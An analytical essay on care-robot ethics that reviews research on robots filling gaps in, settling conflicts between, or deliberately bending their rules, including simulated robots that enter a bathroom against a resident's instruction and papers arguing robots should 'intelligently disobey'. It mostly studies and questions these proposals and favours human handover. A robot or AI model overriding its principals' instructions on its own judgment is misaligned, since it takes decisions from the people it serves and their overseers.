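# Should Social Robots Act Beyond Their Rules? Empathy, Ethical Theory and the Comparison with Health Carers

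## Social robots, their rules and the argument for going beyond them

A social robot works among people and interacts with them, for example as a carer or a companion. Elderly care has attracted particular interest because the number of old people is growing and care workers are in short supply. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications on the ethics of these robots. Their examples include Giraff, which lets a resident meet relatives or care staff remotely; Pepper, a talking humanoid that leads exercises and bingo in care facilities; and Paro, a robotic seal for people with dementia. Leineweber and colleagues use the term only for robots whose main purpose is social interaction. The debate about robots and rules also covers others, such as robots that fetch things and give reminders, and most of its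 cases are imagined or simulated. Leineweber and colleagues warn that much of the discussion rests on "speculative hope and fear".

A rule for a robot is a fixed requirement or prohibition on what it does. Some are constraints built in by designers, such as a limit on how hard an arm may push. Others are the user's instructions or the protocols of the institution where the robot works. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, gave a simulated care robot just two rules. It must not disobey the user's instructions, and it must tell a care worker if a resident acknowledges a medication reminder without taking the medicine. The first rule puts the resident in charge, while the second gives the care staff a say over the same resident. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, ask whether a robot talking to one person is working for that person,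 for the medical provider or relatives who bought it, or for the larger community. Designers can leave this question unanswered as long as all these parties want the same thing.

### Four things that "beyond the rules" can mean

The claim that a robot should act beyond its rules can mean any of four things, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

The mildest way for a robot to go beyond its rules is to fill a gap in them. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017), a paper on teaching, includes the question of whether a robot should stop an elderly person who wants to walk around the house despite some risk of falling. If the robot's designers thought only about reminders and fetching, it may have no rule about this, and it could block the doorway or stand aside without breaking any rule.

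Settling a conflict between rules is different, because the robot has too much guidance. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, a philosopher and a computer scientist who helped to establish machine ethics as a field, discuss a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. They describe a conflict between prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. Respect for the patient's autonomy favours pouring the wine, and the duty to prevent harm favours refusing. They add that the patient's doctor may have told the robot to contact her if he starts to drink heavily, because that would be a sign of depression or would interfere dangerously with his medicines. In that case, the robot should contact the doctor and refuse the wine. The extra instruction removes the conflict,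 so the robot does not have to go beyond its rules. Some apparent conflicts between rules probably arise only because someone forgot to write down what they wanted.

A robot may also depart from a rule that plainly applies. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), written for a competition at a robotics conference, considers a service robot in a care home and a resident who asks it for cigarettes. It argues that an ethical robot should "intelligently disobey" requests with bad implications, explain why, and suggest an alternative if it has one. Researchers call deliberate departures from rules "rule bending" when they benefit someone else. But if the home forbids smoking, the robot that refuses is settling a conflict between rules rather than simply departing from one. Refusing the cigarettes where smoking is allowed, to protect the resident's lungs, would be a pure departure and is much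 harder to defend.

Finally, a robot might do more than duty requires, which philosophers call supererogation. For example, a robot on its evening medication round might find a resident in tears after a telephone call and stay to keep her company after she has taken her pills. It would not have breached any duty by moving on to the next room. People who go beyond their duty earn praise partly because they give something up. A robot gives up nothing of its own by staying, but it uses time it owes to others, such as the man in the next room who is waiting for his medicine.

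### The medication dilemma

One case, which recurs in this literature more than any of these, began as a question about human health workers. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock discussed what to do when patients refuse treatment, and the Andersons turned Buchanan and Brock's cases into a test for machines. In the version in the Andersons' *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, a doctor has recommended a treatment, a competent adult patient has rejected it, and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: to respect the patient's own decision (autonomy), to avoid harming the patient (non-maleficence) and to do the patient good (beneficence).

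In the robot's version of the doctor's case, the treatment is a pill, and trying again means giving another reminder or calling for help. Ramanayake and Nallur describe a robot that reminds a resident to take her medicine. She snoozes the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. It can report this immediately to a care worker elsewhere, who can act quickly, but this takes away some of the resident's control over her own life. It can log the missed dose and reset its timer, which leaves the decision with her but may leave her worse off. Or it can remind her again, which nudges her towards taking the medicine without forcing her. Always choosing this last option does not resolve the dilemma, because if she keeps ignoring the reminders, the robot is in effect letting her skip the dose.

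Which option is right depends on facts that the story leaves out. Ramanayake and Nallur's model includes two of them: the impact of the medicine, on a scale from 1 to 3, and the number of doses in a row that the resident has missed. As either number rises, her expected wellbeing falls, so respecting her choice is likely to do her more harm. For example, missing a third dose of a heart drug is likely to harm her more than skipping a vitamin tablet.

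How freely the patient decides also matters, and it is the hardest fact for a machine to observe. On the Andersons' account, a patient decides autonomously only if she understands her condition well enough and is free of outside pressure and of internal constraints, which could include fear or confusion. Ramanayake and Nallur's robot does not measure any of this. Its model treats the log-and-reset option as respecting autonomy by assuming that the resident meant to miss the dose. If she pressed the button and then forgot, she made no decision for the robot to respect.

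In this dilemma, going beyond the rules means departing from a rule that applies. The simulated robot is required to report a missed pill, whether the pill was trivial or vital, so it departs from that rule if it sends a second reminder instead. If the resident had also told the robot not to bother the staff, it would face a conflict between that instruction and the reporting rule. If it had no reporting rule, it would face a gap in its rules.

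### Ways to put ethics into a machine

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take ethical considerations into account when choosing actions. *Artificial morality* (2005) states the aim as designing artificial agents "to act as if they are moral agents", which leaves aside whether they really are.

In a top-down approach, designers choose the principles and write them into the system before anyone uses it. The principles may come from an ethical theory, such as one that ranks actions by their consequences, or from a legal code. The result is fairly easy to inspect, but Ramanayake and Nallur point out that the rules have to cover every situation that can arise, and that in elderly care it may be impossible to write such a set in advance. They cite an estimate by Cenci and colleagues that adapting one rule-governed autonomous car to local expectations would take nearly 200 rules,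 ordered in several ways.

A bottom-up approach has the machine learn from examples, feedback or its own experience. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, outlined one version in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). Children learn norms by noticing what people usually do and how strongly others react when someone does otherwise. A robot without years of family life could watch films and television instead, with people helping it to label what it sees. People could also teach it directly by demonstration and speech. More recent projects tune large language models for ethical decisions. A system that learns this way can follow local custom closely, but it needs a lot of reliable data and has no independent standard of what is ethical. If the care workers it copies are brusque with confused residents, it may learn to be brusque too.

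Hybrid systems combine fixed principles with learned cases, for example by using the cases to decide when the principles apply. The engineering problem is making them work together, since the designer must still decide which prevails when a learned case contradicts a principle.

Machines can also be classified by what they do with their ethics, regardless of where the ethics came from. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor contrasts implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cash machine that pays out the right amount and an aircraft's ground-proximity alarm. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what should be done, and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. Moor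 also describes a weaker class, machines that merely have ethical effects, and a stronger one, full ethical agents with consciousness and free will, like normal adult humans. He recommends explicit agents as the target for robot ethics.

The distinction matters here because an implicit agent cannot bend a rule for a good reason. A robot hard-wired to report missed pills may serve residents well on most days, but it cannot detect when reporting would do more harm than good. A robot has to be an explicit agent, at least within some narrow area, to go beyond its rules on purpose.

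### The argument in four premises

Why would anyone want such a robot in a care home? The following argument is a reconstruction from several writers, who need not all accept every step:

1. Rules will fail in some social situations.
2. In some of these situations, the robot must act before a person can decide.
3. Ethical theories and empathy would guide the robot better there than its rules alone.
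4. Engineers can make this guidance reliable enough.

Therefore, in those situations, a robot should be able to act beyond its rules.

The claim that rules will sometimes fail is the easiest step in the argument to believe. Anderson and Anderson, in *Robot Be Good*, observe that robots assisting the elderly may meet ethical dilemmas even in seemingly everyday situations. Malle argues in his Robohub essay that human behaviour varies too much for anyone to program all the right responses beforehand, whereas people know a vast number of norms and when it is acceptable to break one. Short lists of rules can also demand too much. Moor notes that Asimov's fictional First Law, under which a robot may not injure a human or through inaction allow one to come to harm, could oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, or to interfere with any plan that carried some risk.

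How often rules fail depends on how much the robot has to do. A Yale Scientific article on the ethicist Wendell Wallach's ideas uses a patient who refuses medication as an example of a situation designers can anticipate. If the robot has little autonomy and little sensitivity to its surroundings, they can program the desired behaviour directly. Malle expects robots of the near future to have specific roles in limited settings, which reduces the number of norms they need. But designers can foresee a situation, such as a missed pill, and still lack a good rule for it, since "always report" is too blunt. They can, and perhaps should, add conditions for the type of medicine and the number of missed doses, until the list becomes too long for anyone to check.

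The claim about time is weaker than it first appears. Malle imagines a robot nurse whose cancer patient begs for more morphine while the supervising doctor is unavailable. If no other clinician can be reached, the robot must either give the drug or leave the patient in pain by waiting. A robot has even less time when a resident steps towards a busy road. In the medication dilemma, by contrast, a robot that is unsure could usually message a care worker. Arnold and Scheutz suggest that a robot may sometimes have to withdraw entirely from a one-on-one exchange, rather than act in place of the people or institutions who should represent their own interests.

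A robot that leaves every hard question to people must still decide when to call them. Ramanayake and Nallur's model counts an immediate report as infringing the resident's autonomy as much as disobeying them would. But staff in their scenario review the robot's log only several times a week, so if the robot just logs a missed dose, days may pass before anyone decides what to do.

The writers disagree about whether ethical theories and empathy would help, particularly about emotion. Moor thinks that a robot without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs, though a database of those needs and their outward signs might partly make up for it. The robot would then infer what people feel without feeling anything itself, which resembles what psychologists call cognitive empathy (working out another person's state of mind) as opposed to affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Malle, however,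 counts it as an advantage that robots will be free of anger, envy and fear, which can bias moral judgement. The two views are compatible if a robot can have the useful part of emotional life without the rest, but neither author shows that it can. Ethical theories raise a different difficulty, because respectable principles recommend different things in the cases of the wine and the missed pill, which is why those cases are hard.

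Critics of machine ethics press hardest on reliability. Moor does not ask for perfection, since people are not perfect either, but he calls computers' lack of common-sense knowledge probably the most serious objection to robot ethics. He wrote that in 2009, and machines have since improved a great deal at commonsense tasks. But the argument for going beyond the rules requires the narrower ability to judge well about a particular resident on a particular evening, in circumstances that the designers are assumed not to have foreseen.

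Someone could accept all four premises and still resist the conclusion, because being competent to make a decision does not give a robot the authority to make it. Moor himself notes that a robot might be competent to choose your next meal, yet you might justifiably prefer to choose it yourself. The claim about urgency partly answers this objection, because a person who cannot be reached cannot exercise authority in time. It does not help when the person with authority is present and able to decide, for example a patient who is refusing to take a pill.

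The literature on elderly care has no agreed answer to this question. Leineweber and colleagues sorted the ethical aspects they found into opportunities, hazards and unsettled questions. The unsettled questions include whether, and when, social robots should be allowed to act without consent to protect someone. Their example comes from Noori and colleagues, who ask what a robot should do if an older person wants to walk on a high-traffic road and the robot can stop him, and then whether it should also stop a person from eating too much. Leineweber and colleagues also list whether robots should have moral capabilities at all, and how pushy a robot may become when it reminds someone to take medicine, a question from van Est and colleagues that is a milder form of the medication dilemma.

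In their review, Leineweber and colleagues label an issue "unsettled" when ethical claims about it conflict or when it is too ambiguous to call a hazard or an opportunity. They searched the literature in early 2023 and did not weigh the arguments or appraise the quality of the publications. They therefore found that the field had not settled the matter by then, but one side could still have the better case. They also argue that sweeping judgements about social robots in elderly care are often misplaced, because so much depends on the setting, the device, its tasks and the wishes of the people who give and receive the care.

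## What a robot can do when its rules fail

The argument for letting robots act beyond their rules begins with the claims that rules will fail in some social situations and that in some of these the robot must act before a person can decide. Legal philosophers made a strong case for the first claim long before anyone built a care robot. Whether the second is true depends more on how the people around the robot organise their work than on the robot itself.

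### Why rules cover too much and too little

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Rereading it does not help, because the people who wrote it never thought about toy cars. Hart called this the open texture of rules and traced it to two limitations of the people who write them. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so they have not settled what they want in the cases they did not imagine. When a child arrives with the toy car, someone has to choose between the child's pleasure and the peace of the park.

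A robot's rules have open texture too. Even a rule that sounds precise, such as "Report any resident who does not take her medicine", doesn't settle whether the robot should report a resident who stirs her crushed tablet into yoghurt and eats half of it.

Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, argued in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that even a perfectly clear rule can fit its purpose badly. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to spare its customers annoyance. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out dogs that would annoy nobody, and under-inclusive because it lets in other sources of annoyance, such as a man shouting into his phone. The reporting rule has both faults. It is meant to protect residents from dosing errors, but it requires the robot to report a skipped vitamin tablet and does not require it to report a resident who takes her heart tablet twice.

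A rule can also work in one room and fail in another. *Immune Moral Models?* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021) describes a telepresence robot that places a video call to a patient's relative. A call from the patient's own room affects only the patient and the relative, but a call from the lounge could also show other patients, who may not want to be on camera. Designers could add an exception for the lounge, but Ramanayake and colleagues think it is almost impossible to anticipate every scenario that would need one.

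Rules will fail, but that does not mean a robot should depart from them when they do. Schauer thought that having rules at all means accepting bad results in some cases, and that this is often worthwhile. Rules let other people predict what will happen, and they keep decisions away from those who would decide badly, which may well include robots. The useful comparison is between the mistakes a robot would make by following the rule every time and those it would make if it were free to judge, which could easily be more numerous.

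### Writing better rules

The obvious response to a bad rule is to write a better one. In 2022, Townsend and colleagues introduced a format for doing so called SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural). A SLEEC rule starts with a default ("if this happens, do that") and adds exceptions that begin with "unless", each with its own instruction.

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine such rules for a humanoid robot in an imagined rehabilitation centre, where patients with diabetes follow a strict diet and an exercise programme. One rule covers pauses in training:

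1. If the patient is not exercising, show her the next exercise after one minute.
2. Unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage her.
3. Unless she has already had encouragement, in which case ask her on the screen how she wants to go on.
4. Unless the exercises have given her physical problems, in which case tell her that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

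Later lines take priority over earlier ones. If a patient stops after six squats out of ten, the robot encourages her. If she still does not move, it stops encouraging her and asks on the screen whether she would like a longer rest or some water. If her knee hurts, it calls the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues connect each line to a principle: the encouragement serves beneficence, the question gives autonomy more weight than the exercise target, and the call to the nurse puts avoiding harm first.

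The rule is sensible, but the order of its lines can make the robot miss a patient's pain. In the formal version, a line takes effect only if the conditions of all the lines above it hold. A patient who finishes all ten squats and then says that her knee hurts does not meet the condition in line 2, so the check stops there and the robot shows her the next exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues put the physical check after the encouragement so that the robot could distinguish a lack of motivation from a real problem. They leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary programming, which covers a collapse but probably not a sore knee.

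The number of exceptions also grows. The rule for starting a session originally dealt with greetings and privacy, but it became three rules after the team considered a patient who wants the door closed in a room that is too warm (26 degrees or more). Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules, but no nurses or patients, reviewed the set. They suggested this change and others, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness.

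De Sanctis and colleagues then tested the software on 750 random combinations of conditions. It chose the expected action every time, with an average delay of 76 milliseconds. The expected actions came from the same nine rules, so the perfect score shows that the software follows its rules faithfully, but not that the rules are right. The software also cannot notice a gap in its rules. When no rule applies, it counts the situation as ethically acceptable, which is correct only if the rules are complete, and De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may not be. To complete them, people have to think of the missing clauses. Computing power is not the obstacle, because even sets of about 300 clauses took less than a third of a second to process, although processing time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses.

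The words in these rules also need definitions. In another SLEEC example, from Townsend and colleagues, a user tells a care robot to open the curtains. The robot obeys unless she is undressed. If she is undressed, it refuses and explains why, but if she is also "highly distressed", it opens them anyway. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, try to turn such words into something a machine can check, using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

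To define "undressed", the user herself scores her clothes and sets a threshold for counting as dressed, for example 0.8. If a T-shirt scores 0.4 and trousers 0.5, they total 0.9 and she is dressed. A hat and one sock total 0.23, so she is undressed, and a second sock adds nothing to the score.

"Highly distressed" takes more work. The robot measures blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and works out how far each reading belongs to the categories low, medium and high, and how far the user's age makes her young, middle-aged or old. There are 81 combinations of these categories, and each has a distress value: 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The robot then takes a weighted average,

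D = (sum of wᵢ × dᵢ) / (sum of wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the distress value of a combination and wᵢ is its weight, meaning how well the worst-fitting of the four inputs matches it. Above 0.6, the robot treats the user as highly distressed. In the worked example, D is 0.635, so it opens the curtains.

But the cut-off of 0.6 is questionable even if we accept the formula. If only medium and high distress apply, an average of 0.635 means that medium has 55% of the weight and high has 45% (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635). High distress carries more weight only above 0.65. Assadi and Inverardi justify 0.6 by saying that high distress dominates above it, which may be true of the shapes they drew but not of the average they define. Vital signs are also only a rough guide to distress. A resident who weeps quietly with a steady pulse would score as calm, while one with a fever might score as distressed. Assadi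 and Inverardi present the case as an illustration and report no trial with people. Their method makes the vague word usable, but somebody still has to decide what it covers, and that decision is now a number that few carers would know how to challenge.

A different approach leaves the rules in ordinary English and has an AI model interpret them. In 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into robots because the laws were in English. Large language models have removed that obstacle. In the Google DeepMind study *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues give a robot a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that precedes every request to the model controlling it.

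They also had models write the rules. One model suggested a dangerous change to an ordinary photograph of a home or office, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another model drew it. The first model then listed instructions that a robot should or should not follow in that scene, and wrote rules to keep it from following the bad ones. They then merged the rules, keeping only those that added something new without creating an ethical conflict.

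A model searched for missing exceptions by describing a situation in which a rule would go wrong, writing an amendment, and repeating the process. One example is Asimov's First Law, which says that a robot may not injure a human being. A robot following this law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because the first cut is an injury. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm, so it can perform the surgery.

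Sermanet and colleagues tested constitutions on ASIMOV, a set of questions based on the altered photographs, hospital injury reports and stories from science fiction. The model decided whether each instruction violated the constitution, and the researchers compared its answer with people's judgement of whether the instruction was undesirable. Agreement was highest with generated constitutions, at 84.3%, which was higher than with no constitution or with constitutions written by people. Amending one generated constitution raised its agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

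A gain of 12 percentage points is good evidence that searching for counterexamples improves rules. Even at its best, though, the robot still disagrees with people about roughly one instruction in six. Amending the rules also has a drawback, because after ten rounds they tended to be general and wordy. "Minimise harm" solves the surgery case only because the model already knows that surgeons cut people to heal them, so the rule now leaves most of the judgement to the model. Sermanet and colleagues note that short, general constitutions depend more on the model being well-intended, while long, detailed ones hold up better when the model is instructed to misbehave. They do not intend their constitutions for uses that require safety guarantees.

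The test is also easier than a robot's actual work. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety research on robots and other physical AI systems, calls static tests of language models a "useful but limited" reference for such machines, because a single action can immediately change the risks around a robot. ASIMOV adds pictures, but each question still covers only one instruction. Its successor, ASIMOV-2.0, introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), adds video and tests whether models can act before a possible accident happens and respect physical limits, such as an arm that can carry only 10 kilograms.

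### Handing the decision to a person

Under both kinds of improved rules, the robot's last step is often to call someone. One generated constitution includes an instruction to "seek guidance or assistance from human supervisors" in unfamiliar situations. Four of the nine rehabilitation rules have the robot call or message a nurse, but none of the nine specifies what it should do if the nurse does not come.

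Malle's robot nurse is in that position, with a patient begging for morphine and no doctor to approve it. In his Robohub essay, Malle poses the question in one sentence and does not answer it. He later hopes for partnerships in which humans and robots act as a "reality check" on each other, but in this case no doctor is available to check the robot.

How bad the situation is depends on the hospital. If another doctor is on call, the robot should ring her. If a nurse is on the ward, she can examine the patient and may have the authority to act. The doctor could also have left instructions allowing one extra dose, no more than once every so many hours, and only if the patient is breathing normally. Pumps that let patients give themselves pain relief already work like this, with limits that a clinician sets in advance. A robot with such instructions does not need to go beyond its rules, because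 the doctor has already decided when it can give the extra dose.

When nobody answers and the doctor left no instructions, waiting is also a choice, and it is cruel if the pain is severe. But too much morphine can stop a patient's breathing, and if the robot misjudges the dose, no one is nearby to save him. Pain is a serious harm, but the doctor can still relieve it when she returns, which favours waiting in most versions of the case while the robot keeps calling, monitors the patient and tells him what it is doing. The case for giving morphine is stronger if the patient is dying, tolerated a larger dose yesterday and will not see a doctor until morning. However, the robot would need to know these facts reliably, and the doctor had most of them when she left, so she could have written the instruction then. The example therefore supports on-call rotas more than it supports robots that prescribe.

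Other cases leave no time to call someone for approval. Ramanayake and colleagues mention a self-driving car that can avoid a crash only by crossing a double white line. But designers can easily foresee this case and write the exception into the rules. A situation supports letting robots go beyond their rules only if it is both urgent and unforeseen. Far fewer situations meet both conditions than meet just one, though a robot that spends years in someone's home will probably encounter some of them.

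Handing over to staff has drawbacks even when someone answers. A robot that calls them whenever it is unsure wastes the time of the people it was supposed to help, and they may start to ignore it. The resident may also not want the staff to know.

### Bending the rule

If nobody can decide in time and no exception applies, the robot can still break the rule on purpose for someone's benefit. Ramanayake and colleagues take their definition of such rule-breaking from Elizabeth Morrison's 2006 study of employees. Under her definition, the person must break the rule intentionally and do so to promote the welfare of one or more stakeholders, meaning people or groups affected by the action. About 60% of the rule-breaking she recorded had motives of this kind, such as working more efficiently, helping a colleague or serving a customer better. Nurses and ambulance staff also break rules for others'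 benefit.

The first condition rules out accidents. A robot that follows a resident into the bathroom because its microphone missed her instruction has not bent a rule. To bend one, it must register that the rule applies, that the action would break it, and that there is a reason to do so anyway. The second condition concerns the aim, not the result, so a well-meant intrusion that helps nobody still meets it. An act can meet both conditions and still be wrong, as when an employee hides a safety report to protect a colleague from dismissal.

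Ramanayake and colleagues ran an online study with 156 participants during the Covid-19 pandemic to find out when people think rule breaking is acceptable. Each participant imagined volunteering at a vaccination centre with limited doses. The government's published schedule gave priority to people at high risk. A local official then suggested giving some of the doses to celebrities aged 20 to 40, who would persuade others to accept the vaccine. Wider vaccination would help protect 300 local people who couldn't be vaccinated because of their weak immune systems. The people who lost their places would wait two more weeks.

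Participants saw one of three versions. In the high-risk version, the people who had to wait were frontline health workers. In the medium-risk version, they were people over 75, who were unlikely to be infected because of movement restrictions but likely to die if they were. In the low-risk version, they were between 50 and 75. Participants gave the most people they would reschedule, the fewest people the celebrities would have to convince, and, on a scale adapted from Morrison's, how likely they were to break the rule.

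| Risk to those who had to wait | Most people they would reschedule | Fewest people the celebrities must convince | Rule-breaking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 49.8% | 43.6% | 3.02 |
| Medium | 34.7% | 42.6% | 2.47 |
| High | 22.4% | 32.8% | 2.10 |

The rule-breaking score fell as the risk rose, and the differences between all three groups were statistically significant. The required benefit did not change significantly. Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that people bend rules when this does little harm and a lot of good, and that robots should do the same. The car should cross the white line to avoid a crash but not to get its passenger to work on time.

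The study supports the part about harm better than the rest. Participants had to answer the first two questions with a number from 1 to 100, so nobody could refuse to reschedule anyone, and we can't tell from the figures how many would have followed the schedule if they could. The rule-breaking score is more informative, but participants gave it after being made to set terms for breaking the rule. It is also unclear whether they thought they were breaking a rule, since a government official had told them that the centre was allowed to reschedule people.

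Ramanayake and colleagues also say that the answers differ from a utilitarian's, who would give all the doses to the celebrities in every version. But a utilitarian counts the harm to people who wait, and that harm was greater in the high-risk version. Nobody told participants how many lives either choice would save, so one would expect a careful utilitarian to be less willing to give the celebrities the doses in that version too.

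Unlike the volunteer, who takes something from one group to help another, a care robot that overrides a resident's instruction for her own good harms and helps the same person, who is often there to object. The vaccine study doesn't cover such cases.

Ramanayake and colleagues point out that some violations, like picking flowers in a public garden, do harm only when many people commit them, and that nobody had yet worked out how to make a machine take this into account. Unlike a nurse who makes a single exception, robots that run the same software will all bend a rule in the same circumstances.

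### The bathroom dilemma

In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2023) describe building what they believed was the first software agent that could bend rules in Morrison's sense. They tested it in a simulation where a robot follows an elderly woman who lives alone. The robot records her daily activities so that others can spot signs of cognitive decline. She goes into the bathroom and tells the robot not to follow. Her visits last 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, but this time she stays longer. The robot can wait outside, go in or leave to charge its battery.

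The robot's control program proposes these actions and passes them, with its sensor data, to an ethical layer, which is software that checks proposed actions on ethical grounds. The layer has three main parts:

- A rule checker marks the actions that would break a rule. The robot must not enter a forbidden room until the resident lifts the ban, must move away when she tells it to, and must not go to charge with more than 25% of its battery left.
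- A utility module scores each action for the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and the robot's availability, which depends mainly on its battery.
- An evaluator compares the situation with a store of expert opinions and can overrule the rule checker.

For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1, disobeying one scores −0.7 and physically restraining the resident scores −1. If she has given no instruction, the score is 0. Wellbeing is more complicated. Heading for the place where the robot last saw her scores a fixed 0.7. For other actions, the score depends on how long she has been out of sight:

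W = 2 / (1 + eˣ) − 1, where x = h(1 − t)(T − 30) / 2 and t = 1 / (1 + e^(p − 2)).

T is the time out of sight in steps of 30 seconds, h is a health score (1 in these tests), and p is the number of past emergencies. The 30 is the average visit plus one standard deviation, or 15 minutes. With no past emergencies, t is 0.88, so x changes slowly. With three, t is 0.27 and x changes about six times as fast. The results are as follows:

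| Time out of sight | Wellbeing score, no past emergencies | Wellbeing score, three past emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps (10 minutes) | 0.29 | 0.95 |
| 30 steps (15 minutes) | 0 | 0 |
| 40 steps (20 minutes) | −0.29 | −0.95 |

After 15 minutes the formula works as one would want, because the score of a resident with a history of emergencies falls much faster. Before that it has the opposite effect, so ten minutes into the visit a resident who has had three emergencies scores far better than one who has had none, though the resident with three is surely the one to worry about.

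The evaluator finds the three stored cases most similar to the current situation and gives closer matches more weight. Each case describes a situation and an action, with an expert opinion on whether the action was acceptable and the intention behind it. One experienced care practitioner validated the cases. The evaluator also uses the robot's "character", a set of priorities from 1 to 10 that whoever sets up the robot can choose. Here wellbeing was set to 9, and autonomy and availability to 3 each. The robot bends a rule only if both the expert opinion and its character favour doing so.

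Ramanayake and Nallur compared this robot with two others. One always followed the three rules. The other, a utilitarian robot, ignored them and chose the action with the best total score.

| Situation | Rule-following robot | Utilitarian robot | Rule-bending robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal visit (20 steps) | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |
| Resident never comes out | Stays out | Enters at step 271 | Enters at step 43 |
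| Slow visit (40 steps) | Stays out | Stays out | Enters at step 43 |
| Normal visit, battery at 8% | Charges at step 26 | Charges at step 1, and leaves again to charge at step 36 | Charges at step 26, then returns to check on her at step 47 |
| Three past emergencies | Stays out | Enters at step 82 | Enters at step 23 |

Steps are counted from the start of each run, so they include the resident's walk to the bathroom. When she never came out, the rule-bending robot entered the bathroom 228 steps, or nearly two hours, before the utilitarian one. If she had fallen, entering earlier could have saved her life. The rule-following robot would have waited outside until its battery ran low.

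The result for rule bending is less impressive given what the other two robots had to work with. Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately gave the rule-following robot an incomplete set of rules, arguing that real rules are incomplete too. But it lacked only one exception, which would have let it enter the bathroom once she had been inside for more than 15 minutes. With that exception, it would have gone in at about the same time as the rule-bending robot. The test therefore shows that rule bending can make up for a missing exception, but not that it can cope with a situation nobody foresaw, because the designers foresaw this one and gave the evaluator expert opinions about it.

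The utilitarian robot's delay comes from the way its options are scored. Staying out earns 1 for obeying, plus a wellbeing score that falls towards −1, so the total approaches zero. Going in appears to count as heading for the place where the robot last saw her, which earns 0.7, but the penalty for disobeying is also 0.7, so the total is exactly zero. The battery affects both totals equally, so staying out always scores slightly higher. By step 271 the gap was only about a millionth of a point, and the robot presumably went in because the program could no longer distinguish the two scores. If the penalty had been 0.5, the robot would have gone in after about 67 steps without sight of her, or 33 minutes. Ramanayake and Nallur say that a real robot would need more accurate scores than the ones they devised for the simulator. They still conclude that purely utilitarian approaches fall short,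 but a tie between arbitrary scores cannot establish that.

The rule-bending robot also had a character that put wellbeing first, while the utilitarian robot gave wellbeing and autonomy equal weight. Some of the rule-bending robot's advantage may come from this difference in priorities rather than from bending rules.

The robot made its mistake when the resident was merely slow. It went in at step 43 and, as Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge, needlessly violated her autonomy. They attribute this to the robot's inability to see through the wall, but any robot outside a bathroom would have the same limitation. If the lengths of her ordinary visits follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them last longer than the average plus one standard deviation, so a robot that goes in at that point would walk in on her several times a month.

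The resident with a history of emergencies fares worse. The robot went in at step 23, less than 12 minutes after the run began, and she had spent part of that time walking to the bathroom. Ramanayake and Nallur count this as a success, because the robot noticed the change in context. By the formula, though, her wellbeing score was still above 0.85 at that point, so the early entry must have some other source, presumably the expert cases. Their description also gives her an ordinary visit of 20 steps, in which case the robot walked in on a woman who was fine. (It is then odd that the utilitarian robot entered at step 82, long after she would have left.)

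None of the three robots could knock or call through the door, and none could ring a relative or alert a care worker without first going in. Any human carer would start by asking "Are you all right in there?", and an answer would settle the matter without an intrusion. Silence would give her a much better reason to open the door than the passage of time does. The dilemma looks like a choice between privacy and safety partly because the simulation left out the actions that protect both.

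### Whether an override is only another rule

One objection to programmed rule bending is that a robot that may break a rule under certain conditions is simply following a longer rule. Ramanayake and colleagues accept this for the simplest kind of override, such as allowing a robot to ignore an elderly person's privacy if she has not moved for ten minutes. Like any other rule, this condition is over-inclusive, because it applies to people who are sound asleep, and under-inclusive, because it misses someone having a seizure, who moves a great deal.

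They reply that the override should draw on knowledge from below, such as expert opinions about particular cases and feedback from users, rather than on conditions that designers fix in advance. This knowledge can then challenge the rules from above. They add that the override is useful even when it is wrong, because designers can learn from repeated attempts to overrule the same rule that it probably needs changing, and then rewrite it.

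Everything the bathroom robot does follows from a fixed procedure, so in one sense the objection is correct. But unlike a rule such as "enter after 15 minutes", the procedure does not state when to enter a bathroom. The robot decides that from example cases, much as a judge reasons from precedents. A carer who thinks it intrudes too soon can change its behaviour by adding a few cases in which waiting was right, without writing a new exception.

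The robot cannot respond to facts that its cases leave out. If the resident has told her daughter that she plans to take a long bath, a person who knew this would wait. The robot's cases record features such as time out of sight and utility scores. Unless they also record plans for a bath, the robot will go in as usual. The list of features that the robot uses to compare cases therefore has the same gaps that Hart and Schauer found in rules.

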